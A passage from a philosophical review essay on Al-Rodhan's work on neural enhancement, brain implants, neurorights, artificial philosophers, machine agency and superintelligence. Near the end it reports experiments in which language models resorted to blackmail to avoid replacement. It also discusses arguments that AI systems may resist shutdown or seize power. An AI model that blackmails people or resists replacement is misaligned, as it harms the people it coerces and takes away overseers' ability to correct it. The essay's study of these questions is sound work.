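Al-Rodhan also argues that fear, anxiety, remorse and guilt are "indispensable and educative". He thinks they make people more resilient and compassionate, so suppressing them with drugs would leave someone worse off in the long run, even if it made them more comfortable for a while.

This is plausible for guilt, which often makes people realize that they have hurt someone, but less plausible for anxiety. A person who has panic attacks in supermarkets learns nothing about supermarkets from them, and according to Al-Rodhan's own evidence, stress makes moral decisions more self-centered. Not every drug that changes moral feeling dulls it. In *Précis of Neuroethics*, the philosopher Joshua May cites controlled studies in which psychedelics such as psilocybin increased compassion. Al-Rodhan ends his 2018 essay by asking, without answering, whether too much compassion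 could also be bad for us.

Francis Fukuyama had made a broader version of the argument in *Transhumanism* (2004), which holds that our good traits depend on our bad ones. Without aggression we could not defend ourselves, he argues, and "if we never felt jealousy, we would also never feel love". He concludes that changing one trait also changes others, with results that nobody can predict. He offers no evidence for these particular pairs, and plenty of people seem to love without much jealousy. His general point is stronger, since some Parkinson's patients who take drugs that imitate dopamine become compulsive gamblers, although their doctors prescribed the drugs only to help them move.

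Fukuyama's other warning concerns equal rights. He argues that liberal societies give everyone the same rights because they believe all people share a human essence that matters more than differences in color, beauty or intelligence. He asks what rights people who altered that essence would claim over those left behind. In *Transhumanism*, a reply to Fukuyama, Bostrom (2004) answers that equality before the law has never required equal abilities. He argues that a conscious alien capable of moral choice would deserve moral standing without any human essence. If "essence" only means the capacity for moral choice, a better memory or a longer life would not remove it.

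Bostrom seems right about what would justify equal rights, but people may not act on it. Al-Rodhan makes the more practical point that human rights law already recognizes everyone's equal worth, yet people have ranked each other by race, religion and sex throughout history. Enhancement would give them another basis for doing so. Bostrom agrees that discrimination for or against enhanced people is a real danger, and he would address it by making enhancements cheap and widely available.

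### One hour with an interface

In 2020 Al-Rodhan added that interfaces change the brain itself, and quickly. He cites *Immediate brain plasticity after one hour of brain-computer interface (BCI)* (2019), by Nierhaus, Sannelli and colleagues, who scanned people's brains with MRI before and after their first hour of practice with an interface. One task was to imagine moving an arm or a foot, and the other was to pick out letters flashing on a screen. Afterwards the grey matter gave a stronger signal in areas relevant to each task, which were toward the back of the brain for the letters and in regions that handle movement and touch for the imagined movements. In the people who had imagined moving, those regions also became more active during the task and more closely coordinated with other regions.

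Al-Rodhan treats this as a case of a device changing a person, and wonders whether anything "underlyingly authentic" would be left after such a sudden change. But the interface used electrodes on the scalp to measure brain activity, according to The Physiological Society's press release. It sent no current into anyone's head, so the change most likely came from people practicing a new skill and seeing how well they did.

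Other kinds of practice have similar effects. Driemeyer, Boyke and colleagues (2008), in *Changes in Gray Matter Induced by Learning*, scanned 20 adults who were learning to juggle and confirmed an earlier finding that juggling increases grey matter in an area that processes visual motion. Al-Rodhan knows that long practice changes the brain, but thinks interfaces differ by changing it faster. He also writes that the effects "are not transient" and may contribute to changes in gene activity that people pass on to their children, although he admits that nobody has studied this. A scan straight after the session cannot show that a change lasts. In the earlier juggling study, the increase in grey matter did not last. *Influence of iTBS on the Acute Neuroplastic Change After BCI Training* cites experiments in which the brain's movement area stayed more excitable for up to 30 minutes after training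 with an interface.

### Does deep brain stimulation change personality?

Deep brain stimulation is a better test because it changes brain activity and can do so for years. Al-Rodhan says that neuroethicists working in clinics have noticed "many instances" of personality change in Parkinson's patients. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) mentions patients who became hypersexual or apathetic, and *Losing Meaning* (2021) cites others who felt alienated or "like a robot".

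It is unclear how common such changes are. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles in 2018. They found a growing number of theoretical papers that mentioned changes to personality, identity or agency, but very few first-hand studies of patients, and many of the reports described single cases. They suspected a "bubble" in which ethicists relied mostly on speculation. They still considered the possible changes a serious ethical concern and called for better ways to measure them. Al-Rodhan's essay appeared two years later and does not mention the review.

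Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, replied that the trials Gilbert's team wanted might not reveal whether stimulation directly causes the changes. A woman whose tremor has gone may become more sociable because she can hold a cup of coffee in company again. Doctors also tend to reduce patients' medication after the operation, which can itself cause apathy.

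The evidence has improved only slowly. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, noted a lack of randomized trials. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) covers 77 publications from the previous ten years. Of these, 65 were reviews or opinion pieces, 10 were interview studies, and only 2 contained quantitative data.

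Researchers also disagree about what would count as a change in personality. *Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025), another review, notes that personality has no generally accepted definition. *Becoming more oneself?* (2017) discusses a proposal that counts even sensory and motor states as part of personality, so that curing a tremor would change it by definition. It also reports interviews with 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom felt that it had made them more themselves. This is a problem for Al-Rodhan's assumption that a sudden change from a device makes a person less authentic, since an illness can also keep people from living as themselves.

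### Insulin and grief

Al-Rodhan illustrates lost agency most clearly by comparing two closed-loop devices. One monitors a diabetic's blood glucose and learns when to release insulin. The other monitors mood and learns when to adjust it. Both make decisions for their owners, but he welcomes the first and fears the second because it might prevent someone from feeling sad at a funeral.

Both devices are automatic, so automation can't be the difference between them. Many diabetics choose their own insulin doses several times a day, whereas nobody decides to grieve. The insulin device therefore more clearly takes over a decision its owner used to make, so giving up a decision can't be the difference either.

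A better explanation is that grief is a response to a reason. The mourner is sad because someone she loved has died. If a device kept her cheerful, her feelings would no longer match what she knew and cared about. A blood glucose level isn't about anything, so a device that corrects it breaks no such connection. On this account, the mourner loses authenticity first, and loses agency only if the missing grief affects what she does, for example if she never thinks to call her brother.

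The mood device may also affect her judgment of the device itself. A diabetic can tell from her readings that the pump is wrong, but a mourner who feels fine may see no reason to switch the mood device off. Some scientists who work on adaptive stimulators share this concern. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 30% of the scientists raised unwanted effects on personality and identity, including mania, and some worried about patients who do not recognize that their mental state is causing them problems. One scientist drew much the same contrast as Al-Rodhan, but used a cardiac pacemaker as the example instead of an insulin device.

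Under either explanation, some devices that act on mood could still be acceptable. Severe depression can also separate people's feelings from their reasons. In 2021 Katherine Scangos and colleagues described a woman whose depression had resisted other treatments. They gave her an implant that detected a pattern of brain activity linked to her symptoms and responded with six seconds of stimulation, and she improved quickly. If such a device leaves its user able to mourn, it probably gives her more agency than it takes away. This depends on whether the device can tell depression from grief and on who can turn it off.

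"Brainjacking", an attack on a person's brain implant, is a simpler threat because it would reduce that person's agency however agency is defined. Al-Rodhan cites work suggesting that an attacker could stop an implant from working or, with some knowledge of the patient, cause pain or alter emotions.

### The Berlin experiment

Al-Rodhan suggests that neuroscience may eventually do away with the traditional idea of free will. He describes an experiment at the Bernstein Center in Berlin, which Chun Siong Soon, John-Dylan Haynes and colleagues published in 2008. Volunteers in a brain scanner pressed a button with their left or right index finger whenever they liked, and reported when they had made up their minds. The researchers could predict which button a person would press from brain activity up to seven seconds before the conscious decision. Al-Rodhan concludes that the volunteers' brains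 "had decided" before they knew it.

The predictions were right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So the early activity may have been only a slight leaning toward one option, which the volunteer could still have gone against. The volunteers also had no reason to care which option they chose, so it is not surprising if a small bias in the brain tipped the balance. This tells us little about how people make decisions they deliberate about, such as whether to marry.

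May's reply would work even if the predictions were perfect. He compares a person to a corporation. Tim Cook, he writes, was only one small part of Apple, and the company could still act as an agent when Cook, its chief executive, did not know the reasons for many of its decisions. Similarly, conscious thought is only one part of a person, and a choice that begins unconsciously can still be that person's own. He thinks we should revise our idea of free will rather than abandon it.

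May is also much calmer than Al-Rodhan about intervening in the brain. Stimulation may change someone's personality, but so do puberty, university, military service, parenthood and bereavement. He thinks the main danger specific to brain interventions is overconfidence, since doctors don't know exactly why deep brain stimulation works even for Parkinson's disease. His comparison with these life events is a good answer to the complaint that such changes are unnatural. It is less reassuring about closed-loop devices, because their manufacturers can update the software.

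### Hidden enhancement and trust

Al-Rodhan expects some future interfaces to be too small for anyone else to notice. He mentions "neural dust", sensors smaller than a grain of rice. He argues that people will feel betrayed when they find out that a colleague has been using such a device to stay alert, and that trust will suffer throughout society.

He supports this with research on oxytocin, a hormone that he says shapes trust. The best-known evidence is a 2005 experiment by Michael Kosfeld and colleagues, in which people who inhaled oxytocin handed more money to a stranger who might not return it. Carolyn Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2020 with several hundred people and found no overall effect. The hormone may still matter in other ways, but the argument doesn't need it, because it is common knowledge that people dislike being deceived.

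However, they would resent the deception, not necessarily the device. Few people feel betrayed by a colleague who drinks coffee. Al-Rodhan asks whether it would be unfair for a student with several jobs to take a drug to make up for lost study time. If an employer allowed interfaces and people were open about using them, trust might survive. A duty to disclose them would have its own drawback, because an implant can reveal that its owner has epilepsy or depression.

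### Regulation and neurorights

Al-Rodhan wants strict regulation, especially of devices that companies sell for non-medical purposes. He argues that people cannot resist enhancement unaided and that weak oversight would let companies accumulate too much power and data. He also applies Robert Goodin's argument about nicotine to smart pills, some of whose users are barely adults. Goodin argued that if people become addicted before they are old enough to decide rationally, much of the responsibility falls on the producers and regulators.

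In *The Rise of Neurotechnology Calls for a Parallel Focus on Neurorights*, Al-Rodhan praises a Chilean bill against the abuse of technologies that augment human abilities. "Neurorights" are proposed legal protections for the brain and mind. The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste and colleagues named privacy, identity, agency and equality as the priorities. In 2021, Chile amended its constitution to require the law to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the American company Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had used one of its headsets. That case concerned a device that records brain activity, and the court has not yet said how the amendment applies to devices that alter a user's mood.

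UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It does not bind them, and Ashouri, Weh and colleagues explain in *Neurotechnology through the lens of users* (2026) that it needs national laws to give it force. They consider the rules for non-medical devices inadequate, partly because companies can still test their own products without outside review.

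The European Commission's ethics advisers have come closest to Al-Rodhan's concerns. In *Governing neuro-AI*, a non-binding statement from the Ethics Advice Mechanism in September 2026, they argue that protecting personal data is not enough when a system can infer people's mental states and influence them through continuous feedback. They want regulators to look at the whole infrastructure, including devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices. They also say that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed, and that rules should be proportionate to what the technology can do now and what it may plausibly do later.

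Patients have already been harmed because a manufacturer stopped supporting their implants. Second Sight ended support for its retinal implants in 2019 and nearly went out of business the following year. According to Ashouri and colleagues, people with the implants had almost no help until a new company took over the technology in 2023. In his 2020 essay, Al-Rodhan observes that the law treats prosthetics as property and may need to treat a device differently once it has become part of someone's sense of self. The essay does not discuss abandoned implants, but a law of that kind could require manufacturers to guarantee repairs and spare parts for as long as the patient needs them.

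## Machines and enhanced humans as agents and philosophers

Al-Rodhan expects technology to change philosophers as well as the human nature they study. People with enhanced minds would become "transphilosophers", and machines that reason about philosophical questions would be artificial philosophers. Objections below without a named source do not come from published critics.

### Better minds for hard problems

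Al-Rodhan takes the case for better philosophers from Mark Walker and Phil Torres. In *Prolegomena to Any Future Philosophy* (2002), Walker starts from the apparent gap between what philosophers want to know and what humans can find out. Some philosophers deny the gap exists. Pragmatists lower their ambitions, and Thomas Nagel carries on though he expects mostly to fail. Walker instead proposes raising philosophers' abilities.

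Walker's reason is evolutionary. No chimpanzee will ever understand the *Critique of Pure Reason*, and natural selection produced human intelligence too, so there may be truths that no human can even formulate. He suggests that a primate with a brain of 2,200 cubic centimetres, compared with our 1,300, might be able to think them, though he admits that organization may matter more than size. He also considers supercomputers and selective breeding. He says that whether any of this would work is an empirical question, and he leaves open whether it would be ethical, since the new beings might turn on us.

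Torres goes further in *The Future of Philosophy is CYBORG* (2020). Ted wants to move a one-ton boulder. He could spend years lifting weights and still fail, or he could build a crane. Torres concludes that most philosophers would do better to help develop mind-expanding technologies than to keep working on problems that have defeated everyone so far. (Torres has since become a prominent critic of transhumanism.)

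Ted can see whether the crane has moved the boulder, but it is less clear what would count as progress on free will. Philosophers disagree about it partly because they have different convictions about what freedom requires, and a cleverer philosopher might trace the consequences of each conviction without showing which one to start from. If humans instead lack the necessary concepts, as Colin McGinn thinks, a better mind could help, but the rest of us would not understand its solution.

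Al-Rodhan himself cautions that a superior mind may not answer our questions about the good, the true and the beautiful if its conception of them has nothing in common with ours. This is a good point, and it weakens his hope, in the same paper, that algorithms will discover moral principles that human philosophers have missed. If a machine proposed a principle that we found repugnant, it would be hard to tell whether it understood more than we do or just cared about different things.

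"Nothing in common" is probably too strong. Donald Davidson argued that all languages can be translated into one another, and one might argue similarly that if a machine's idea of the good didn't overlap with ours at all, we would have no reason to call it an idea of the good. Walker replies to Davidson that translation could fail in only one direction. An adult can put everything a five-year-old says into adult language, but not the other way round. So the more worrying possibility is a machine that understands our values but has others that we can't understand.

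### AlphaGo, the Turing test and Delphi

In 2022 Al-Rodhan supported his prediction about artificial philosophers with several examples of what AI could already do. One was AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Al-Rodhan writes that it learned from nothing but the rules and its own games, and so became "a reflective and creative entity". But the paper he cites, *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), describes a later program, AlphaGo Zero. The version that beat Lee had also learned from human experts' moves. This looks like a slip, because Al-Rodhan had distinguished the two programs in a 2018 essay.

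The correction barely weakens his argument, because the later program is a better example. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program began with random moves and played against itself, while a neural network learned to predict its moves and the eventual winner. After three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. It also found strategies that no human had taught it, so it is fair to call it "creative", but not "reflective", since it never considered whether winning at Go was worth doing. It could learn by itself only because the rules of Go determine who has won, and philosophy has no such rules.

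Al-Rodhan wrote that no AI had passed the Turing test and that some people expected one to do so within ten to twenty years. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if a judge exchanging written messages with it and a person cannot reliably tell which is which. An AI passed less than three years after Al-Rodhan wrote. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes, and the judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that judges picked GPT-5 59% of the time in a later experiment with 15-minute chats.

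To do this, the models needed instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%. Judges tended to take typos and gaps in knowledge as signs of a human. Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" instead of intelligence. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model has now passed in Finnish, but notes that other versions of the test have given different results. Al-Rodhan was too cautious about the date, but passing the test by imitating human errors does not show that a machine can do philosophy.

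His third example was Delphi, a model that researchers trained on 1.7 million moral judgments about everyday situations. Al-Rodhan reports that it reflected an average American's values with 92.1% accuracy. The figure comes from the first version of *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), where it is the highest rate at which human raters accepted the model's answers. But a model that always agreed with the average American could never discover a moral principle that the average American had missed, which is what Al-Rodhan needs a machine to do.

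*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that Delphi could only approximate the judgments of the population it had learned from, yet presented them as verdicts on what people ought to do. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) found that Delphi sometimes contradicted itself. For example, Delphi rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong.

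General-purpose chatbots have since replaced specialized models like Delphi. In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues found that Americans rated moral advice from GPT-4o slightly higher than advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes an ethics column for the *New York Times*. This result is more impressive than agreement with the average person, but the study measured how good the advice seemed to readers, who may just have preferred GPT-4o's tone.

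### From proofs to philosophy

Mathematics now provides much better evidence for Al-Rodhan's prediction than anything he cited. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) discusses an example, found with the AI model Fable, that disproves a long-standing algebra conjecture in three or more dimensions. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that in November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem about the limits of computation open since the late 1970s.

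Machines have already answered questions that generations of specialists could not. Enhanced humans have done nothing comparable, because today's drugs and devices barely improve a healthy person's thinking. If this continues, artificial philosophers will arrive well before transphilosophers.

It's harder to say how far success in mathematics will carry over to philosophy. Tao notes that the algebra counterexample is extremely quick to verify, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP come in versions that a computer can check line by line. Parts of philosophy can also be checked this way. Gustaf Arrhenius, for instance, proved that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find plausible. AI could presumably prove more theorems of this kind, and they would be contributions to philosophy.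 But we can't use Arrhenius's theorem or a proof checker to determine which condition to give up.

Direct evidence of original philosophy by AI is thinner. In 2023 Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett and put the same ten questions to the model and to Dennett. Experts on Dennett picked his answer from a set of five 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. This shows that a fairly old model could imitate a philosopher surprisingly well, but not that it could produce original philosophy. In a better experiment, referees who didn't know who had written an argument would judge whether it was new and sound, and researchers would check some years later whether philosophers were still using it.

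Al-Rodhan calls it "a short step" from AI's uses in science to new philosophical hypotheses, provided that machines first learn about human values. That condition makes sense for ethics, but it is unclear why a machine would need to know what people value to have a new idea about time or causation.

### When is a machine an agent?

Philosophers in the tradition of Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson connect agency with intention. For them, an agent is roughly something that acts for reasons. Whether machines can have intentions is controversial, and Al-Rodhan tries to avoid the dispute by proposing to treat machines as agents whenever they appear to have the qualities that characterize humans. On his theory of human nature, that means they must appear emotional, amoral and egoistic.

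Suppose an AI assistant books a trip for its owner. When the airline cancels the flight, the assistant compares the alternatives, argues with the refund desk and explains why it chose the train. Its developers have trained it to give no weight to its own interests or survival. In 2022, Al-Rodhan wrote that machines are agents *if* they have the three qualities, which leaves open whether a machine that lacks one could still be an agent. But *Artificial Intelligent Agents* (2018), the essay he cites for the test, treats the qualities as prerequisites, so the assistant would fail because it lacks egoism. If the assistant isn't an agent, the reason seems to be that it doesn't really understand or intend anything, rather than that it is unselfish.

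A simple malicious program could have two parts, each of which restarts the other whenever the user deletes it, and show the message "Please stop, I'm frightened" at every attempt. This program protects itself, starts without a moral sense and displays fear, so it passes if appearances are enough. Al-Rodhan could answer that a printed sentence doesn't prove emotion. He could also rely on the 2018 version, which requires self-awareness and a capacity for "moral choices and accountability". That would exclude the program, but it would also change the meaning of "amoral", which in his theory of human nature means only lacking inborn moral knowledge and so applies even to simple machines.

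In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 language models from several companies in fictional office scenarios, and many of them sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Developers regard such behavior as a fault and try to train it out. Under Al-Rodhan's egoism requirement, however, a model that met his other conditions could count as an agent only if that training failed.

The test depends heavily on Al-Rodhan's theory. If Daniel Batson is right that empathy can produce truly altruistic motives, egoism doesn't characterize all human action, and the test would cast doubt on whether a person who acted only for others was an agent. Someone who rejects the theory could keep the general principle and supply a different list of human qualities. But the principle also has a problem, because a quality such as sleeping can be typical of human agents without being necessary for agency.

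### Agency and moral status

Al-Rodhan used the same three qualities in 2018 to decide which machines deserve rights and in 2022 to decide which are agents, without explaining why one list should answer both questions. Agency concerns what something can do, while moral status concerns whether it matters for its own sake. A newborn baby matters a great deal but can do very little. A company can sign contracts and break promises, but closing it down doesn't wrong the company itself.

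Some philosophers make rights depend on agency. An article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute cites Tibor Machan, who argued in 1991 that animals have no rights because they have no moral responsibilities. The usual objection is that babies have no moral responsibilities either. Al-Rodhan acknowledges that people differ in their abilities and still have rights, but he sets requirements that babies would fail. He ends the 2018 essay by calling for research controls so that machines never meet the requirements, because he thinks machines that did would lead to the collapse of civilization.

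His January 2026 essay, *Homo HURAQUS 2050 and the Disruptive Techno-Convergence Era* (Blog of the APA), adds reasoning, "auto-memory", self-preservation, goal-directed behavior and moral or ethical awareness to emotionality, amorality and egoism. He calls these relevant criteria for rights, dignity and responsibilities. The longer list is more flexible than the old test, and it at least adds moral awareness without dropping amorality. But he doesn't say how many criteria a machine must meet, or which of them bear on rights and which on responsibilities. A chess program reasons towards a goal, for example, but it is unclear whether that counts for a little, or for nothing until the other qualities are present.

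### Do appearances suffice?

In his February 2026 essay on superintelligence, Al-Rodhan warns that machines that convincingly appear conscious blur the line between simulation and real experience. He is right, but this is hard to reconcile with the 2022 proposal to judge machines by how they appear. GPT-4.5 seemed much more human when researchers instructed it to play a character. If appearances determined whether a machine is an agent, someone could change the answer by adding or deleting a paragraph of instructions.

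Outward behavior is weaker evidence of feeling in a language model than in a person. The best argument for relying on it is that we have nothing else to go on with other people, but other people have brains like ours and learned to say "I'm sad" while being sad. A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so it would produce the same words whether or not it felt anything. Jonathan Birch, a winner of Al-Rodhan's book prize, calls this the gaming problem.

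Researchers who study AI consciousness have therefore examined how AI systems work internally. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues drew up 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness, such as whether a system has a limited-capacity workspace that makes information available to all its parts. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, and no obvious technical barrier to building one. The theories behind their method may be wrong, but a persona prompt can't change its results. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argued that companies should already be assessing their systems and preparing policies. They treat consciousness and robust agency as separate reasons a machine might matter morally. That supports Al-Rodhan's view that agency is relevant, but it also shows how he could have kept the two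 questions separate.

### Homo HURAQUS and dignity

Homo HURAQUS is Al-Rodhan's name for a hybrid or enhanced being that might live alongside humans, or replace them, by about 2050. HURAQUS stands for humanoid robotics, AI superintelligence, quantum intelligence and synthetic biology. He introduced the term in a December 2025 statement, where he also calls it "a conceptual marker" of where technology is heading. Elsewhere he writes of a Homo HURAQUS society and "Homo HURAQUS governance".

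This makes the idea hard to test. If it is a forecast of a particular being, it is much less likely than superintelligence alone, because all four technologies would have to succeed and then combine. Al-Rodhan gives no reason why they must. A superintelligence wouldn't need legs or engineered cells, and quantum computers are known to speed up only certain kinds of calculation. If the idea is a label for several technologies advancing at once, it is harmless, but no event before 2050 could refute it. Al-Rodhan also writes that the convergence "cannot be halted, but it can be guided", and in the same statement describes humanity as possibly the last species able to choose a different path.

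In February 2026 Al-Rodhan added that Homo HURAQUS changes the nature of dignity, which he now presents as "a principle linked to intelligence and agency, not biology alone". On this view, an intelligent machine could have dignity whatever it is made of. But if intelligence confers dignity, people with severe cognitive disabilities would seem to have less of it, which he surely doesn't believe. The word "alone" may let him avoid this conclusion, since humans could have dignity by birth while machines would need intelligence and agency to have it.

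The same essay offers subjective experience as a different basis for moral concern. Machines that had it would "warrant moral consideration", although giving full moral status to beings without vulnerability or accountability might undermine human dignity. Experience is the more convincing basis, because a machine that can suffer is already vulnerable, however clever it is, and we don't require accountability from babies.

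### A will to dominate

Al-Rodhan fears that a conscious superintelligence might develop an *animus dominandi*, a will to dominate like the one he attributes to humans. It could manipulate people's thinking, use brain-computer interfaces against them, or seize power grids and nuclear command systems. He also warns that even without such a will, an AI told to stop climate change might get rid of humanity because that was the most efficient solution.

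The second danger is a standard concern in AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Nick Bostrom later, that a capable system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, since both help it achieve the goal. The system needs neither consciousness nor a love of power. Al-Rodhan adds that consciousness would increase the danger. However, his account of the human will to dominate relies on the rewarding effects of dopamine and other brain chemicals, and he doesn't say what would serve the same function in a machine.

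This is one of the few points on which an experiment could distinguish his view from the standard one. If he is right, signs of a will to dominate should become stronger as systems acquire more of the features that theories associate with consciousness, whereas if Omohundro is right, they should depend on a system's goals and how well it can plan. The blackmail experiments slightly favor Omohundro, because the models misbehaved when something threatened their position or goals, and few researchers thought they were conscious. But the experiments didn't compare more conscious systems with less conscious ones, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

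Al-Rodhan (2020), in *A Neurophilosophy of Two Technological Game-Changers*, makes a better argument that doesn't rely on brain chemistry. A superintelligence designed to be cooperative might still conclude that it was in a Hobbesian state of nature, where nobody can trust anyone, and strike first. He also asks what the social contract could offer a being that really was superior to everyone else in it.

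In the same essay he mentions the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that one party dominates another if it has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if it never does, so a kind master still dominates his slave. Al-Rodhan could have developed this idea further. On Pettit's view, a perfectly benevolent superintelligence would dominate us if we had no means of stopping it. Giving it the right goals would not be enough, and people would need to keep some real power over it. Many alignment researchers also want to preserve human control, but usually in case the goals turn out wrong, whereas Pettit's argument would apply even if everyone knew the goals were right.

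### The nine dignity needs

To govern machines and enhanced humans, Al-Rodhan relies on nine "dignity needs": reason, security, human rights, accountability, transparency, justice, opportunity, innovation and inclusiveness. In 2018 he thought societies would have to guarantee these needs to machines that qualified for rights. In his 2025 and 2026 essays, they mainly protect humans, and he suggests that safeguarding dignity may be "the ultimate alignment problem".

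The AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 already include much of the list: human rights, security, transparency, accountability and inclusive growth. The list also can't replace technical work on alignment, because it includes no method for giving a system a particular goal or finding out which goal it has.

It could still help governments decide what to demand of developers, but they would need to know what to do when the needs conflict. Suppose a company discovers that its new model can help people design a dangerous virus. Publishing the details would be more transparent, but keeping them secret would be more secure, and releasing the model anyway may promote innovation. Al-Rodhan says that all nine needs must be preserved, which doesn't help governments choose when that is impossible. In 2015 he proposed a "dignity scale" for governance. A version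 for AI might let people measure whether a law had made things better or worse, but neither of his 2026 essays tries to construct one.
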